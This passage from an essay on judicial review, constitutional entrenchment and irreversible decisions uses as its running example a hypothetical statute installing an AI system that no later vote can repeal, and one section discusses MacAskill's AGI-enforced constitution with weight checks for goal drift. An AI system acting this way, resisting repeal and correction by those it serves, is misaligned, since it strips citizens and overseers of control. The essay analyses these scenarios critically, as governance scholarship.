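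The formula leaves open how to estimate *p*, which is the hardest question. Supporters of the charter might put the chance that it violates religious freedom at 2%, and opponents at 90%. A 5% threshold is also easy to meet, since almost any serious complaint has at least a 5% chance of being right. Fallon warns that courts should not strike down every law that someone can plausibly claim violates a right. A low threshold might be tolerable for laws that forbid their own repeal, because there would be few of them, but not for every government action with irreversible effects.

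### When judges and legislators make the same mistakes

A second veto is useful only if the second institution catches what the first missed. Suppose legislators consider 100 bills that would violate a right and 100 that would not. They misjudge 20% of each kind, so they pass 20 violating bills and reject 20 harmless ones. A court then reviews the bills they pass, and its judges also misjudge 20% of each kind. The last column of the table assumes that each violation lasts 100 years and each wrongly blocked bill is delayed by five years.

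| Arrangement | Violating bills that become law | Harmless bills blocked | Total years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | 20 | 20 | 2,100 |
| Court whose mistakes are independent | 4 | 36 | 580 |
| Court that copies the legislature's view half the time | 12 | 28 | 1,340 |
| Court that makes exactly the same mistakes | 20 | 20 | 2,100 |

Every row has 40 mistakes. Judges who are no wiser than legislators do not reduce that number, but if their mistakes are independent, they prevent 16 violations and block 16 more harmless bills. That trade is worthwhile when violations last much longer than delays. If both lasted five years, the mistakes in every row would add up to 200 years, and the second veto would achieve nothing.

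The result also depends on how many bills violate rights. If violations last 100 years and delays last five, an independent second veto does more good than harm when more than about 5% of bills violate rights. If both last five years, more than half of bills would have to violate rights, and few people would say that half do in a healthy democracy. These thresholds are the same as before.

Fallon recognizes that the second institution needs a different point of view. He expects judges to have one because they see how a law affects particular people, sometimes in ways legislators did not foresee, and because their training makes them attentive to how earlier generations understood rights. Neither advantage helps much with version 3, because a court would have to rule before the system had affected anyone, and there is little history of rights against an AI system that runs public services.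 If the developer wrongly assured both legislators and judges that the system would obey a vote for repeal, both institutions would probably make the same mistake. An independent technical test of the system might then be more useful than a second group that relies on the developer's evidence.

Judges are more likely to catch a mistake if its cause is public hostility to a group. Doherty and Pevnick's *In Defense of Judicial Review* defends the practice on this ground. Unlike Fallon, they argue that courts are likely to protect unpopular people better than legislatures do. They attribute this to incentives and do not claim that judges reason better. Legislators seeking re-election can gain votes by punishing groups the public dislikes, whereas federal judges serve for life.

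Doherty and Pevnick cite an early study in which about 90% of Americans endorsed free speech whatever a person's views. Support was lower for particular speakers in the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. In that survey, 80% of respondents would let a socialist speak in their community, 70% someone opposed to religion, 62% a racist and only 43% an anti-American Muslim. These figures date from 2010 or earlier. They also cite Barbara Gamble's study of three decades of ballot measures, in which voters approved more than three-quarters of those restricting civil rights but only a third of all substantive measures.

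Doherty and Pevnick's example of a court resisting this pressure is *Plyler v. Doe* (1982). In 1975 Texas stopped funding the education of children who were in the country illegally and let school districts turn them away. The state said it wanted to save money and deter illegal immigration. Denying jobs to the children's parents would have deterred it more, but employers who depended on their labour would have objected. The Supreme Court struck down the law. Doherty and Pevnick care less about the result than about the fact that the justices on both sides argued about what rights the children had.

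This evidence challenges Waldron's assumption that most people in a healthy democracy are committed to minority rights. It also partly answers his complaint that defenders of judicial review always expect elites to be more sympathetic to minorities, since the research Doherty and Pevnick review finds that political elites are more tolerant than the general public. But surveys about speakers and library books do not show how often legislatures violate rights, and ballot measures bypass legislatures. Doherty and Pevnick acknowledge that their argument is compatible with weaker review or with making rulings easier to overturn.

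Their argument would apply most strongly to the example statute if legislators had supported the charter because voters disliked the religious community. If legislators instead failed to notice that a clause on sabotage prevented repeal, judges' freedom from elections would not help them notice it, though their habit of reading legal texts closely might.

### Rights on both sides

Fallon concedes that his argument does not apply when fundamental rights conflict and over-enforcing one means under-enforcing another. The dispute over the charter may be such a case. The community appeals to religious freedom, while the charter's supporters say that a common education protects children. If a court wrongly sided with the community, the children would lose a right as well as a useful policy. Fallon would have judges defer heavily to the legislature here, or not intervene. The second veto therefore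 gives the community little help against the content of the charter, even under version 3.

Judicial review is more useful against the ban on repeal. If a court removed only the ban, the children would keep whatever protection the charter gives them for as long as voters supported it. Supporters of the ban could object that it is there because a future majority might abandon the children. But the children would lose their protection only if a later legislature repealed it, whereas the ban would stop every later legislature from correcting any mistakes in the charter.

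Waldron has argued elsewhere that self-government is itself a right, so every case about legislation would have a right on both sides. Fallon thinks it reasonable to rank freedoms such as speech and religion above a general right to self-government, though he does not defend that ranking at length. Under version 3, self-government itself is on both sides, because today's voters would be using their right to govern themselves to take that right away from later voters.

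A veto also doesn't help people endangered by the lack of a law. Fallon himself mentions *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories. He also discusses Ran Hirschl's study of Israel, Canada, South Africa and New Zealand, where courts enforcing new bills of rights strengthened privacy and free expression but did little for economic equality and sometimes obstructed it. If a legislature passed a law to protect people from a dangerous AI system, a court with a second veto could block the law. Fallon's assumption that action is riskier than inaction is much weaker here than for version 3, because private companies may build the system if the legislature does nothing.

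### Whether a right answer exists apart from democracy

In *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, a reply to Fallon, Hutchinson rejects the idea that anyone can measure outcomes against a moral truth independent of democratic debate. He thinks Waldron and Fallon both rely on such a truth. Without one, he argues, it makes no sense to ask how often courts and legislatures get rights wrong, and people can compare institutions only by how well they let citizens take part, which courts do badly. If Hutchinson is right, the *p* in the formula does not refer to anything.

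The formula can avoid this objection if *p* is redefined, for example as the probability that later citizens would reject the law after an open debate. Estimating that probability does not require a moral truth. This definition also gives Hutchinson a reason to worry about version 3, because he regards any past consensus as only a starting point for further argument. If 90% of citizens came to want repeal, his view would not explain why the 60% who voted for the law should prevail.

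Hutchinson likes Fallon's idea of several veto points, but he would not give one to judges, whom he considers an elite much like the legislators they are supposed to check. He would prefer a more representative body that included non-lawyers and whose members had secure terms of office. Following Thomas Jefferson, he also suggests that all fundamental laws might lapse every ten years so that citizens could meet and choose again. A violation could then last no more than ten years without a new decision. If wrongly blocking a decision delayed it by five years, the threshold for intervention would rise from about 5% to 33%, and the legislature could be left to make many more of its own mistakes.

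## Whether an entrenched bill of rights is itself a lock-in

Jefferson's objection to permanent laws also applies to bills of rights. He wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and he calculated from mortality tables that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. He thought that enforcing one for longer was an act of force, not of right. The religious community's best legal defence against the example statute would be an older bill of rights that today's voters did not write and a bare majority of them cannot change. If the trouble with version 3 is that nobody can repeal it, the community seems to be asking a court to use one permanent rule to strike down another.

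*Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) collects several forms of this objection. How can government rest on consent if a convention settled the main questions before anyone now alive could consent? Why should a framework ratified two centuries ago have so much power today, and why should a minority be able to prevent its amendment? In the United States, thirteen of the fifty states can block an amendment, and the thirteen least populous together have less than 5% of the population.

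### Policies, rights and the power to revise

The force of the objection depends on what a constitution entrenches. Americans entrenched a policy in 1919, when the Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol, and they needed another amendment to repeal it in 1933. Version 3 also entrenches a policy, in far more detail. An entrenched right normally leaves the legislature more choices. A ban on torture, for example, rules out one way of questioning suspects but leaves all the others.

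A constitution could also entrench only the power to revise, with a rule that no law may prevent its own repeal. In version 3, this rule would remove only the ban on repeal.

But politicians can present a policy as a right. In early 1861 both houses of Congress approved, by the necessary two-thirds, an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to keep the slave states in the Union by guaranteeing what slaveholders regarded as their property. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. The slave states were a minority that feared permanent defeat, so permanent protection for a minority can protect the wrong people.

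### Ulysses and the mast

The usual defence of entrenchment is that a people can bind itself for its own good, as a person can. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to tie him to the mast and leave him there, however much he begs, until the ship has passed the island. The political theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard model of precommitment in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. To precommit is to act now so that a choice you fear making will be harder to make later, without relying on willpower. Someone who hands over their car keys before a party is precommitting.

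In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes Spinoza, who applied the story of Ulysses to kings and thought a sensible king tells his judges to ignore any command of his that breaks established law. In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), Kis explains that Ulysses remains in charge of himself throughout because he is clear-headed when he orders his crew to bind him, he knows he will not be later, and the crew add no judgment of their own. In the same way, voters in calm times might foresee a panic and ask judges to hold them to their principles until it passes.

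Elster came to doubt that constitutions work like this. In 1979 he had suggested that voters who elect representatives for fixed terms, with no power to recall them, are protecting themselves against their own impulsiveness. In *My Most Regretted Statements*, Elster (2017) admits that no electorate ever did this. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and he points out that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. Seip's remark fits version 3 well, because the 60% who vote for the charter are afraid of other people winning an election, not of becoming irrational themselves.

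Holmes defends entrenchment without assuming that anyone is irrational. As Kis reports it, his argument is that people cannot decide anything together without a procedure for deciding, and they will never settle anything else if that procedure is always open to challenge. Founders who make the procedure hard to change are therefore helping later generations to govern themselves. Waldron replies that fixing a voting procedure is not precommitment, because it does not rule out any particular decision. His reply shows that Holmes's argument justifies only fixing how a people decides, whereas a bill of rights also fixes some of the decisions themselves.

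Waldron's main objection, in *Precommitment and disagreement* (1998), is that a society divided about rights is not like one person guarding against a known weakness. Suppose the founders favour one view of religious freedom by 60 to 40, and a generation later voters favour the rival view by the same margin. Both views had sensible supporters each time and only the numbers have changed, so there is no reason to treat the first majority's view as the people's real judgment and the second's as a lapse of reason.

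*Law and Disagreement* gives the example of Bridget, who decides after long doubt to believe in a personal God. She locks up her theology books, gives the key to a friend and tells the friend never to return it. Months later the doubts come back and she asks for the key. A friend who refuses is taking one side in an argument Bridget is having with herself, rather than protecting her from temporary madness.

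In the lecture *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares Elster's title, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story this is easy, because he warned them what the Sirens would do to him. In politics, whoever enforces the constraint has to decide whether a new majority has panicked or changed its mind. Waldron argues that judges, unlike the crew, have no exact orders to follow and must use their own judgment to apply a phrase such as "religious freedom". He thinks a rule that slowed down legislation would be enough to deal with real panics, because they pass quickly.

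Kis accepts both of these differences but thinks Waldron's argument would also count against elected legislatures. Legislators are also a tiny part of the people, they vote according to their own convictions, and most citizens may disagree with the result. If that is enough to end self-government, Rousseau was right that a people with an elected assembly lives in servitude, which Waldron does not believe. Kis would compare procedures instead of states of mind. Reasonable people who disagree might still bind themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to allow correct decisions, as long as they keep control of the officials they authorize.

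This reply reconciles judicial review with self-government, but it doesn't show that courts decide better than legislatures. The condition about control is more useful here. American voters keep some control over their judges through the politicians who appoint them, but nobody has any control over the system in version 3. That system also has no instructions to release anyone from its constraints once the danger has passed.

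### The bar on binding successors

Some legal systems would defeat version 3 without a bill of rights, because they do not let one legislature limit the powers of the next. The doctrine is strongest in Britain. In 1919 Parliament set rules for compensating owners whose land the state took, and provided that inconsistent rules should have no effect. A 1925 housing law offered less to owners of slum property, some of whom argued that the 1919 Act still protected them. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), holding that the later law prevailed because Parliament could not limit its own future powers.

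If a British Parliament passed version 3 and a later Parliament repealed it, judges who followed that case would treat the repeal as law. The clause that made repeal a breach of the charter would lapse with the rest of the charter, and officials could lawfully shut down the system. The community would not have to prove that the charter violated its religious freedom. Waldron would have little reason to object, since the judges would be enforcing an elected majority's latest decision over an earlier one.

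Some legislatures can bind their successors to a procedure. In 1929 New South Wales provided that its parliament could not abolish the upper house without a referendum, and that repealing this requirement also needed a referendum. In 1930 a new majority tried to do both without a referendum, and the courts stopped it. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, upheld that result in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), because an imperial statute obliged the state's legislature to follow whatever procedure its own laws laid down for such changes. Voters could still approve the abolition in a referendum, whereas under version 3 no vote of any kind has an effect.

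American law has a similar doctrine, with a large exception for contracts. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold a vast area of land to speculators who had bribed most of the members voting for the sale, and the next legislature cancelled it. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court agreed that one legislature can repeal another's general laws, but held that Georgia could not take back land that buyers had already acquired by contract. "The past cannot be recalled by the most absolute power," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote. A company with a long contract to run the AI system might rely on that case, but it would have to overcome *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). There the Court let Mississippi shut down a lottery that held a 25-year charter, because no legislature can bargain away its authority over public health and morals.

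The doctrine removes only legal obstacles. In 1931 the British Parliament undertook not to legislate for Canada without Canada's consent. Lord Sankey, a British judge, said in 1935 that Parliament could legally ignore this promise, but that this is "theory and has no relation to realities". A Parliament that repealed version 3 after the system had taken over the police might likewise find that its legal power had no practical effect.

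### Clauses that nobody may amend

A large enough majority could get around the rule against binding successors by writing version 3 into the constitution. Some countries therefore limit what a constitutional amendment can do.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Its drafters had seen the Reichstag give its power away in March 1933. With Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, the Reichstag used the constitution's amendment procedure to let Hitler's government make laws alone, including laws that departed from the constitution. Version 3 would transfer less power, and to a machine instead of a cabinet. But Article 20 requires all state authority to come from the people, which would be very hard to reconcile with a police force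 that no vote could affect.

In 1970 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court read the clause narrowly. By five votes to three, it upheld an amendment that let the state conceal telephone surveillance from the people being monitored and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. The majority held that the clause prevents legislators from abandoning a principle but not from modifying how it applies. Under Article 146, the Basic Law itself ceases to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, although lawyers dispute whether a new one could drop the protected principles.

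India's constitution has no such clause, but in *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973) the Supreme Court found an implied one. The judges held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution, including the fundamental rights, but could not alter its basic structure. Indira Gandhi's government responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that the amending power had no limits and that no court could question its use. The Court struck this down in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), reasoning that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one.

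Israel has thirteen basic laws instead of a complete constitution, and the Knesset, its single-chamber parliament, passes them by the same procedure as any other law. In July 2023 it amended one of them to stop courts from reviewing whether decisions by the government and its ministers were reasonable. In *Movement for Quality Government v. Knesset* (2024), twelve of the Supreme Court's fifteen justices held that the court may review basic laws and intervene in extreme cases, and eight voted to void this amendment.

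*The HCJ Strikes Back* (Cohen and Shany, 2024) explains that most of the twelve justices who accepted the court's power to review the amendment thought the Israeli people had never authorized the Knesset to change the country's core identity as a Jewish and democratic state. They also saw the court as the only real check on a coalition that controls both government and parliament. Four of the twelve would still have let the amendment stand, three by reading it narrowly and one because it was not extreme enough to strike down. Justice David Mintz, who rejected the power altogether, thought it undemocratic for the court to have the last word.

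The twelve-vote holding is more relevant to version 3 than the eight-vote decision. The amendment took a power away from judges, and a new Knesset majority could have given it back. The eight did have an argument about elections, since courts had used the reasonableness test to stop outgoing governments from introducing vote-winning policies during a campaign. But version 3 would take power away from every later legislature, which is far more extreme than limiting one ground of judicial review.

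Two days later, the court considered an amendment that made it much harder to remove a serving prime minister and protected Benjamin Netanyahu during his criminal trial. It ruled, by six votes to five, that the amendment would apply only from the next Knesset term. Such a delay partly answers Seip, because legislators who must wait for an election before a rule takes effect cannot be sure whom they are binding. It would do little about version 3, whose supporters want it to apply whoever wins.

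Courts that review amendments create some permanence of their own. A supermajority can amend the constitution if judges misread an ordinary right, but if they wrongly place something in its basic structure, only later judges or a new constitution can correct them. Judges decided both *Kesavananda* and the case on the Israeli amendment by a one-vote margin. Esther Hayut, the Israeli court's outgoing president, wrote that the court might reconsider its power over basic laws if the Knesset made them significantly harder to amend. That would be a reasonable compromise where the danger is a narrow majority acting in haste. But a supermajority can also pass a law that nobody can repeal, and people born afterwards would be bound by it however large the majority was.

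### When the enforcer is an AI system

All of these limits depend on judges, who can change their minds and whom others eventually replace. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), MacAskill describes a constitution that would not need them:

1. The founders set up an institution with a constitution, and align an AGI system so that it understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
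2. They give the system the power to enforce it.
3. They store copies of the system's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in several places.
4. They reload the original system to check that the systems doing the daily work, which keep learning, still have their original goals.

He compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Alexander Hamilton, asking them what the US Constitution means, and treating their answers as decisive.

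In 1791 Hamilton thought Congress had the power to create a national bank, and Madison argued in the House of Representatives that it did not. In 1816, as president, Madison signed a law creating another one, because he thought that Congress, the courts and the public had accepted the first bank for long enough to settle the question. An enforcer modelled on Madison's views in 1791 would overrule his decision in 1816, and the check in step 4 would treat his change of mind as a fault.

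A country can gain from reinterpreting its constitution, as Canada did. The 1867 Act that served as its constitution allowed the appointment of "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1928 Canada's Supreme Court held that this excluded women, because the words had excluded them in 1867. The Privy Council reversed the decision the next year, and Lord Sankey described the constitution as a living tree, capable of growth. The Act's drafters would probably have agreed with the Supreme Court. The philosopher Wil Waluchow borrows Sankey's phrase in *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), where he defends charters of rights against Waldron by treating them as something judges develop case by case, like the common law.

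The more freely judges reinterpret a right, the less they are carrying out the people's instructions, which was Waldron's complaint about their independent judgment. MacAskill's system would avoid that complaint because it would follow its instructions exactly, as Ulysses's crew did. But it would make Waldron's objection about disagreement much stronger, since it would impose one generation's side of an argument on all later generations.

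Judges also get replaced. They die or retire, and politicians choose successors who grew up with different ideas. MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of any set of values. Judges who doubt their institution's founding principles also sometimes overturn bad precedents. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could detect such doubts in an AI system with tools that read its thoughts, and could usually then modify the system's design.

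An AI enforcer need not be so rigid. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI models already resemble judges, because both need some further principle to choose between answers when their sources, precedent for judges and patterns in training data for models, allow several. Caputo pairs Dworkin's theory of interpretation with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. Dworkin's ideal judge looks for the principles that fit a community's past decisions and show them in their best moral light. A system that reasoned this way might well have ruled that women could sit in the Canadian Senate.

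Its designers would then have locked in a way of reasoning instead of a list of answers. That is better, but citizens would still have to live with conclusions they could not reject, and Dworkin never assumed that judges using his method would always be right. Caputo asks how far the past should bind the present. Courts can keep reopening that question, but under MacAskill's arrangement the founders would answer it once.

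Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), doubt that AI can take human judgment out of constitutional law. They put the questions from the Supreme Court's recent rulings on abortion and affirmative action to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The two models largely agreed, but their answers changed with the wording of the question, and both reversed their answers every time they were given counterarguments that a first-year law student could make. Much stronger models have since replaced these two, so the reversals are weak evidence about what a future AI enforcer would do.

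But Coan and Surden's main point does not depend on the models being weak. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgments removed from one stage of interpretation reappear at another. If an enforcer never wavered, the important judgments would be made by whoever trained it, wrote its instructions and described each new case to it. Finnveden and colleagues would reduce this influence by briefing several fresh copies in different ways and letting some copies advise on how to brief the others, but the founders would still have chosen the copies' shared values.

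### Entrenching only the power to revise

A rule against unrepealable laws also restricts later majorities, because a majority that sincerely wanted version 3 could not have it. But this restriction differs from the others for a reason the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A parliament's power can be continuing, so that each parliament can undo what earlier ones did, or self-embracing, so that one parliament can limit all its successors. Every generation can have continuing power, but once one generation uses self-embracing power, no other can have it. Jefferson complained that the dead were governing the living, and the only power this rule takes from each generation is the power to do that to the next. This answers the objection about consent better than any defence of an entrenched right does.

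The rule would itself need protection, because if a bare majority could repeal it, legislators who wanted version 3 would repeal it first. A referendum requirement like the one in New South Wales would make repeal harder, but a popular enough charter could still become permanent. Making the rule unamendable would prevent that, but it would also put one thing permanently beyond the voters' control. That is a real drawback, though voters would lose only the ability to overrule people who come after them.

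The scope of the rule is harder to decide. The power to repeal a law means little if the government can jail its critics or cancel elections, so the rule might have to protect voting and political speech. Dworkin would add freedom of conscience, and he might be right if one system taught every child in a country. But people will disagree about each addition, and the rule would gradually become the kind of bill of rights Waldron objects to. A narrow rule would cover only provisions that forbid repeal and powers to resist the officials who carry out a repeal. Judges could apply it without a theory of democracy, and it would cover version 3 but not version 2.

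It matters here too whether judges or an AI system do the enforcing. Finnveden and colleagues include democratic decision-making among the values that an AI-based institution could preserve, so a country could in principle build an AI system whose only task was to keep repeal possible. The system would have to decide what counted as a free vote and a genuine repeal, and if it decided badly, no citizen could overrule it. Judges would also make mistakes on these questions, but later judges could correct them.

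Even with such a rule, repeal could come too late for the religious community. If thirty years of schooling under the charter emptied its congregations, repeal would not bring the members back. An entrenched right to religious freedom might prevent that loss, but only if the judges interpreting it agreed with the community about what the right requires.

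## How courts have treated decisions that cannot be undone

To prevent a loss like those emptied congregations, a court would have to rule before it happened, relying on a forecast. No court has considered a law like version 3, but judges have ruled on nuclear power and climate change, where a ruling after the harm would come too late. They have disagreed about how far a court may act on a forecast.

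### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces plutonium, which operators can recycle as fuel but which could also be used in weapons. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued and lost in a local court. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have written more concrete rules for breeders than the Atomic Energy Act contained, and it feared for individual freedom as well as public safety if industry came to rely on breeders. It asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Act was valid.

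In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It agreed that the decision to use nuclear energy affects citizens so deeply that only parliament may make it, but held that parliament had made it and bore the political responsibility for the consequences. The judges wrote that only the future would show whether breeder reactors were useful or harmful, and that courts should not substitute their own assessment for that of the political branches, because no legal criteria existed for making one. They saw little purpose even in taking evidence about the feared threat to freedom, which depended on very general political developments.

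The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The judges accepted that this still left some risk of an accident, which the executive would have to assess. They said that the acceptable probability must be lower when the possible harm is more serious. They preferred the Act's open wording to fixed limits because it would let the safety standard rise as science advanced. They also held that the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision if new developments cast doubt on it.

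The court could more easily leave this decision to parliament because the decision could still be changed. Kalkar was a prototype, and the judges expected no decision about industrial use before the 1990s. According to a history of the project, *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, the builders finished the reactor in 1985 but never got permission to run it, because the party governing the state had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in 1991. Twenty years later parliament set closing dates for the country's nuclear plants. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) largely upheld that law too, but found it unreasonable to stop two companies from generating much of the electricity they had been allotted in 2002. Parliament could therefore reverse its nuclear policy within limits, but the radioactive waste would remain.

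### Emissions now and freedom later

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was stricter with parliament in 2021. The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, and set annual emission limits for each sector until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set further limits by ordinance in 2025. Young people in Germany, residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations challenged the Act. In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, usually called *Neubauer* after one of the claimants, the court unanimously held that the Act violated the rights of the individual claimants living in Germany. The claimants abroad lost, and the associations had no standing.

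The judges did not find that Germany had failed to protect the claimants from climate change itself. Parliament has wide discretion over how to protect life and health, and its plan was not plainly inadequate. They objected to the restrictions that later laws would have to impose. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The Act permits emissions now. Nobody knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale, so the resulting warming is largely irreversible.
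2. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. Parliament had adopted the Paris Agreement's limit on warming, well below 2°C and preferably 1.5°C, so the amount Germany can still emit is finite.
3. Emissions before 2030 use up that amount. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, so the state would later have to restrict nearly every kind of freedom, perhaps very suddenly.
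4. The claimants already hold these freedoms, and the present law already determines part of the later restriction.
5. Parliament must therefore share the burden fairly over time, and plan early enough for people to adapt.

The judges illustrated the last step with transport. A ban on carbon-emitting vehicles and factories takes away little freedom if a country already has carbon-neutral ones, but it would be drastic if nobody had developed an alternative. They described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", meaning that they protect a person's freedom in later years as well as today.

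This also explains why the claimants could sue before any restriction existed. The Federal Constitutional Court held that future harm can be enough, certainly where a course of events "once embarked upon, can no longer be corrected", because a complaint might be futile by the time the restrictions arrived. The claimants did not have to belong to a minority, and they could sue even though the restrictions would fall on almost everyone in Germany. They did have to be alive, because the judges held that people not yet born do not yet have rights of their own, although the state has a duty towards them.

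The court also explained why it would not leave the meaning of Article 20a to parliament. Democratic politics follows short election cycles, so it tends to neglect problems that need attention over decades, and the people those problems will affect most do not yet have a voice in it. Ely would have recognized the concern for people without a voice. But the German judges could rely on an explicit constitutional text, which his theory does not require. Elected politicians had added that text by a two-thirds majority in 1994.

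The judges also had a calculation by an official advisory council that Germany could emit 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and have a 67% chance of helping to keep warming to 1.75°C. The emissions allowed up to 2030 would leave barely a year's worth of that total. The judges considered the method sound but the figure too uncertain to enforce. It rested on estimates by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which had put the world's remaining budget for 1.5°C at 420 gigatonnes from 2018. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could shift that by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. The court therefore held that the risk was serious enough to require precautions, without finding that the permitted amounts were too high. This was a sensible response to evidence of a danger whose size was uncertain.

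The existing limits stayed in force, and parliament had until the end of 2022 to improve the rules for the years after 2030. The court's press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that a single government plan in 2025 was not enough. Parliament had at least to set in law how often further plans were due, and to ensure that they were made early and extended far enough into the future. It also had to decide the size of the later limits itself or give the government detailed criteria. Voting on the government's ordinances could not replace this, because such votes lack the public debate involved in passing a law.

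Parliament amended the Act less than two months after the court published its ruling. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, the amendment brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045, raised the emissions cut for 2030 from 55% to 65%, and added a cut of 88% by 2040. The court had not asked for a stricter target for 2030. Bloomberg's *Merkel Bloc Tries To Regain Momentum With Broad Climate Overhaul* suggests that parliament went further because an election was four months away and the Greens were leading in the polls. The judges had blamed the election cycle for neglect of the future, but in this case it seems to have made politicians act faster. Parliament amended the Act again in 2024, and Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Luisa Neubauer, have since sued again, arguing that the government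 has reversed parts of the 2021 reform.

### Strasbourg and Seoul

An association of older Swiss women and four women suing individually complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, which exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights set an especially high threshold for the four women and let only the association's claim proceed. This was the reverse of Germany, where only the individuals had been able to sue. The court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life by sixteen votes to one, and unanimously found that Switzerland had denied the association access to a court, according to Jusletter's *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*.

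Switzerland's main failing was that it had not set a carbon budget or otherwise worked out how much it could still emit. The judges gave governments a wide choice of measures but less freedom over whether to have adequate targets, and they did not tell Switzerland which measures to adopt. The Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* notes that the Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises how the judgment is carried out.

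South Korea's law had almost the same gap as Germany's. It required emissions to fall at least 35% below their 2018 level by 2030 and gave no figure for 2031 to 2049. The claimants in the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case No. 2020HunMa389* (2024) included members of a youth organisation, small children, and one child who was a fetus when the complaint began. The court left the 2030 target in place. It held that the lack of targets after 2030 shifted too much of the burden to the future, and that the legislature must set long-term targets itself.

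The court gave the legislature until 28 February 2026. International IDEA's *Do-Hyun Kim et al v South Korea (Constitutional Court, 2024)* reports that the legislature missed the deadline, partly because of political instability and elections. In a deliberative poll, about 300 randomly selected citizens recommended making more of the cuts early. In September 2026, six and a half years after the first complaint, new targets became law, requiring cuts of 53–61% by 2035, 69–80% by 2040 and 84–90% by 2045.

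In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights considered Norway's decision to license oil and gas exploration in the Barents Sea without first assessing the emissions from burning whatever companies found. The court found no violation, because Norway could still make that assessment before it allowed production.

### Two American cases

Twenty-one young people sued the United States government in 2015, claiming a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They asked a federal court to order a national plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), an appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was harming some of the plaintiffs and that government policy had contributed to it. But it held that judges had no power to order and supervise such a plan, which would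 involve many policy choices, and that the plaintiffs had to persuade politicians or voters instead. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences as an asteroid approaches. She argued that the Constitution cannot permit a government to destroy the nation. The plaintiffs revised their claim, but the appeals court ordered its dismissal in 2024 and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025.

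Sixteen young people in Montana won with a narrower request. They challenged a state law that forbade agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing the environmental effects of projects such as mines and power plants, relying on the state constitution's guarantee of a clean and healthful environment. After a trial in 2023, a judge found that the plaintiffs' injuries would become more severe and irreversible if the state did not act. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), the state's supreme court ruled six to one that the right includes a stable climate, and stopped the state from applying the ban. The court did not say which projects agencies should refuse. In 2025, the legislature responded with amendments that limited which emissions a review should cover.

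The results differed partly because the federal constitution does not mention the environment, and partly because the plaintiffs sought different remedies. A court can set aside one prohibition in a single order, whereas the plan sought in *Juliana* might have kept judges involved in energy policy for decades.

### Whether the judges took over political choices

Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter on the main point in the Swiss case, thought the majority had gone beyond what the court could legitimately do. Many Swiss politicians agreed, and in June 2024 both chambers of parliament passed declarations accusing the court of judicial activism. Bickel's difficulty is sharpest here because the people themselves had voted, narrowly rejecting a stricter carbon dioxide law in a 2021 referendum. A citizen who voted against that law could put Waldron's questions to the court, and its judges, most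 of whom come from other countries, would have even weaker answers than the American justices Waldron had in mind.

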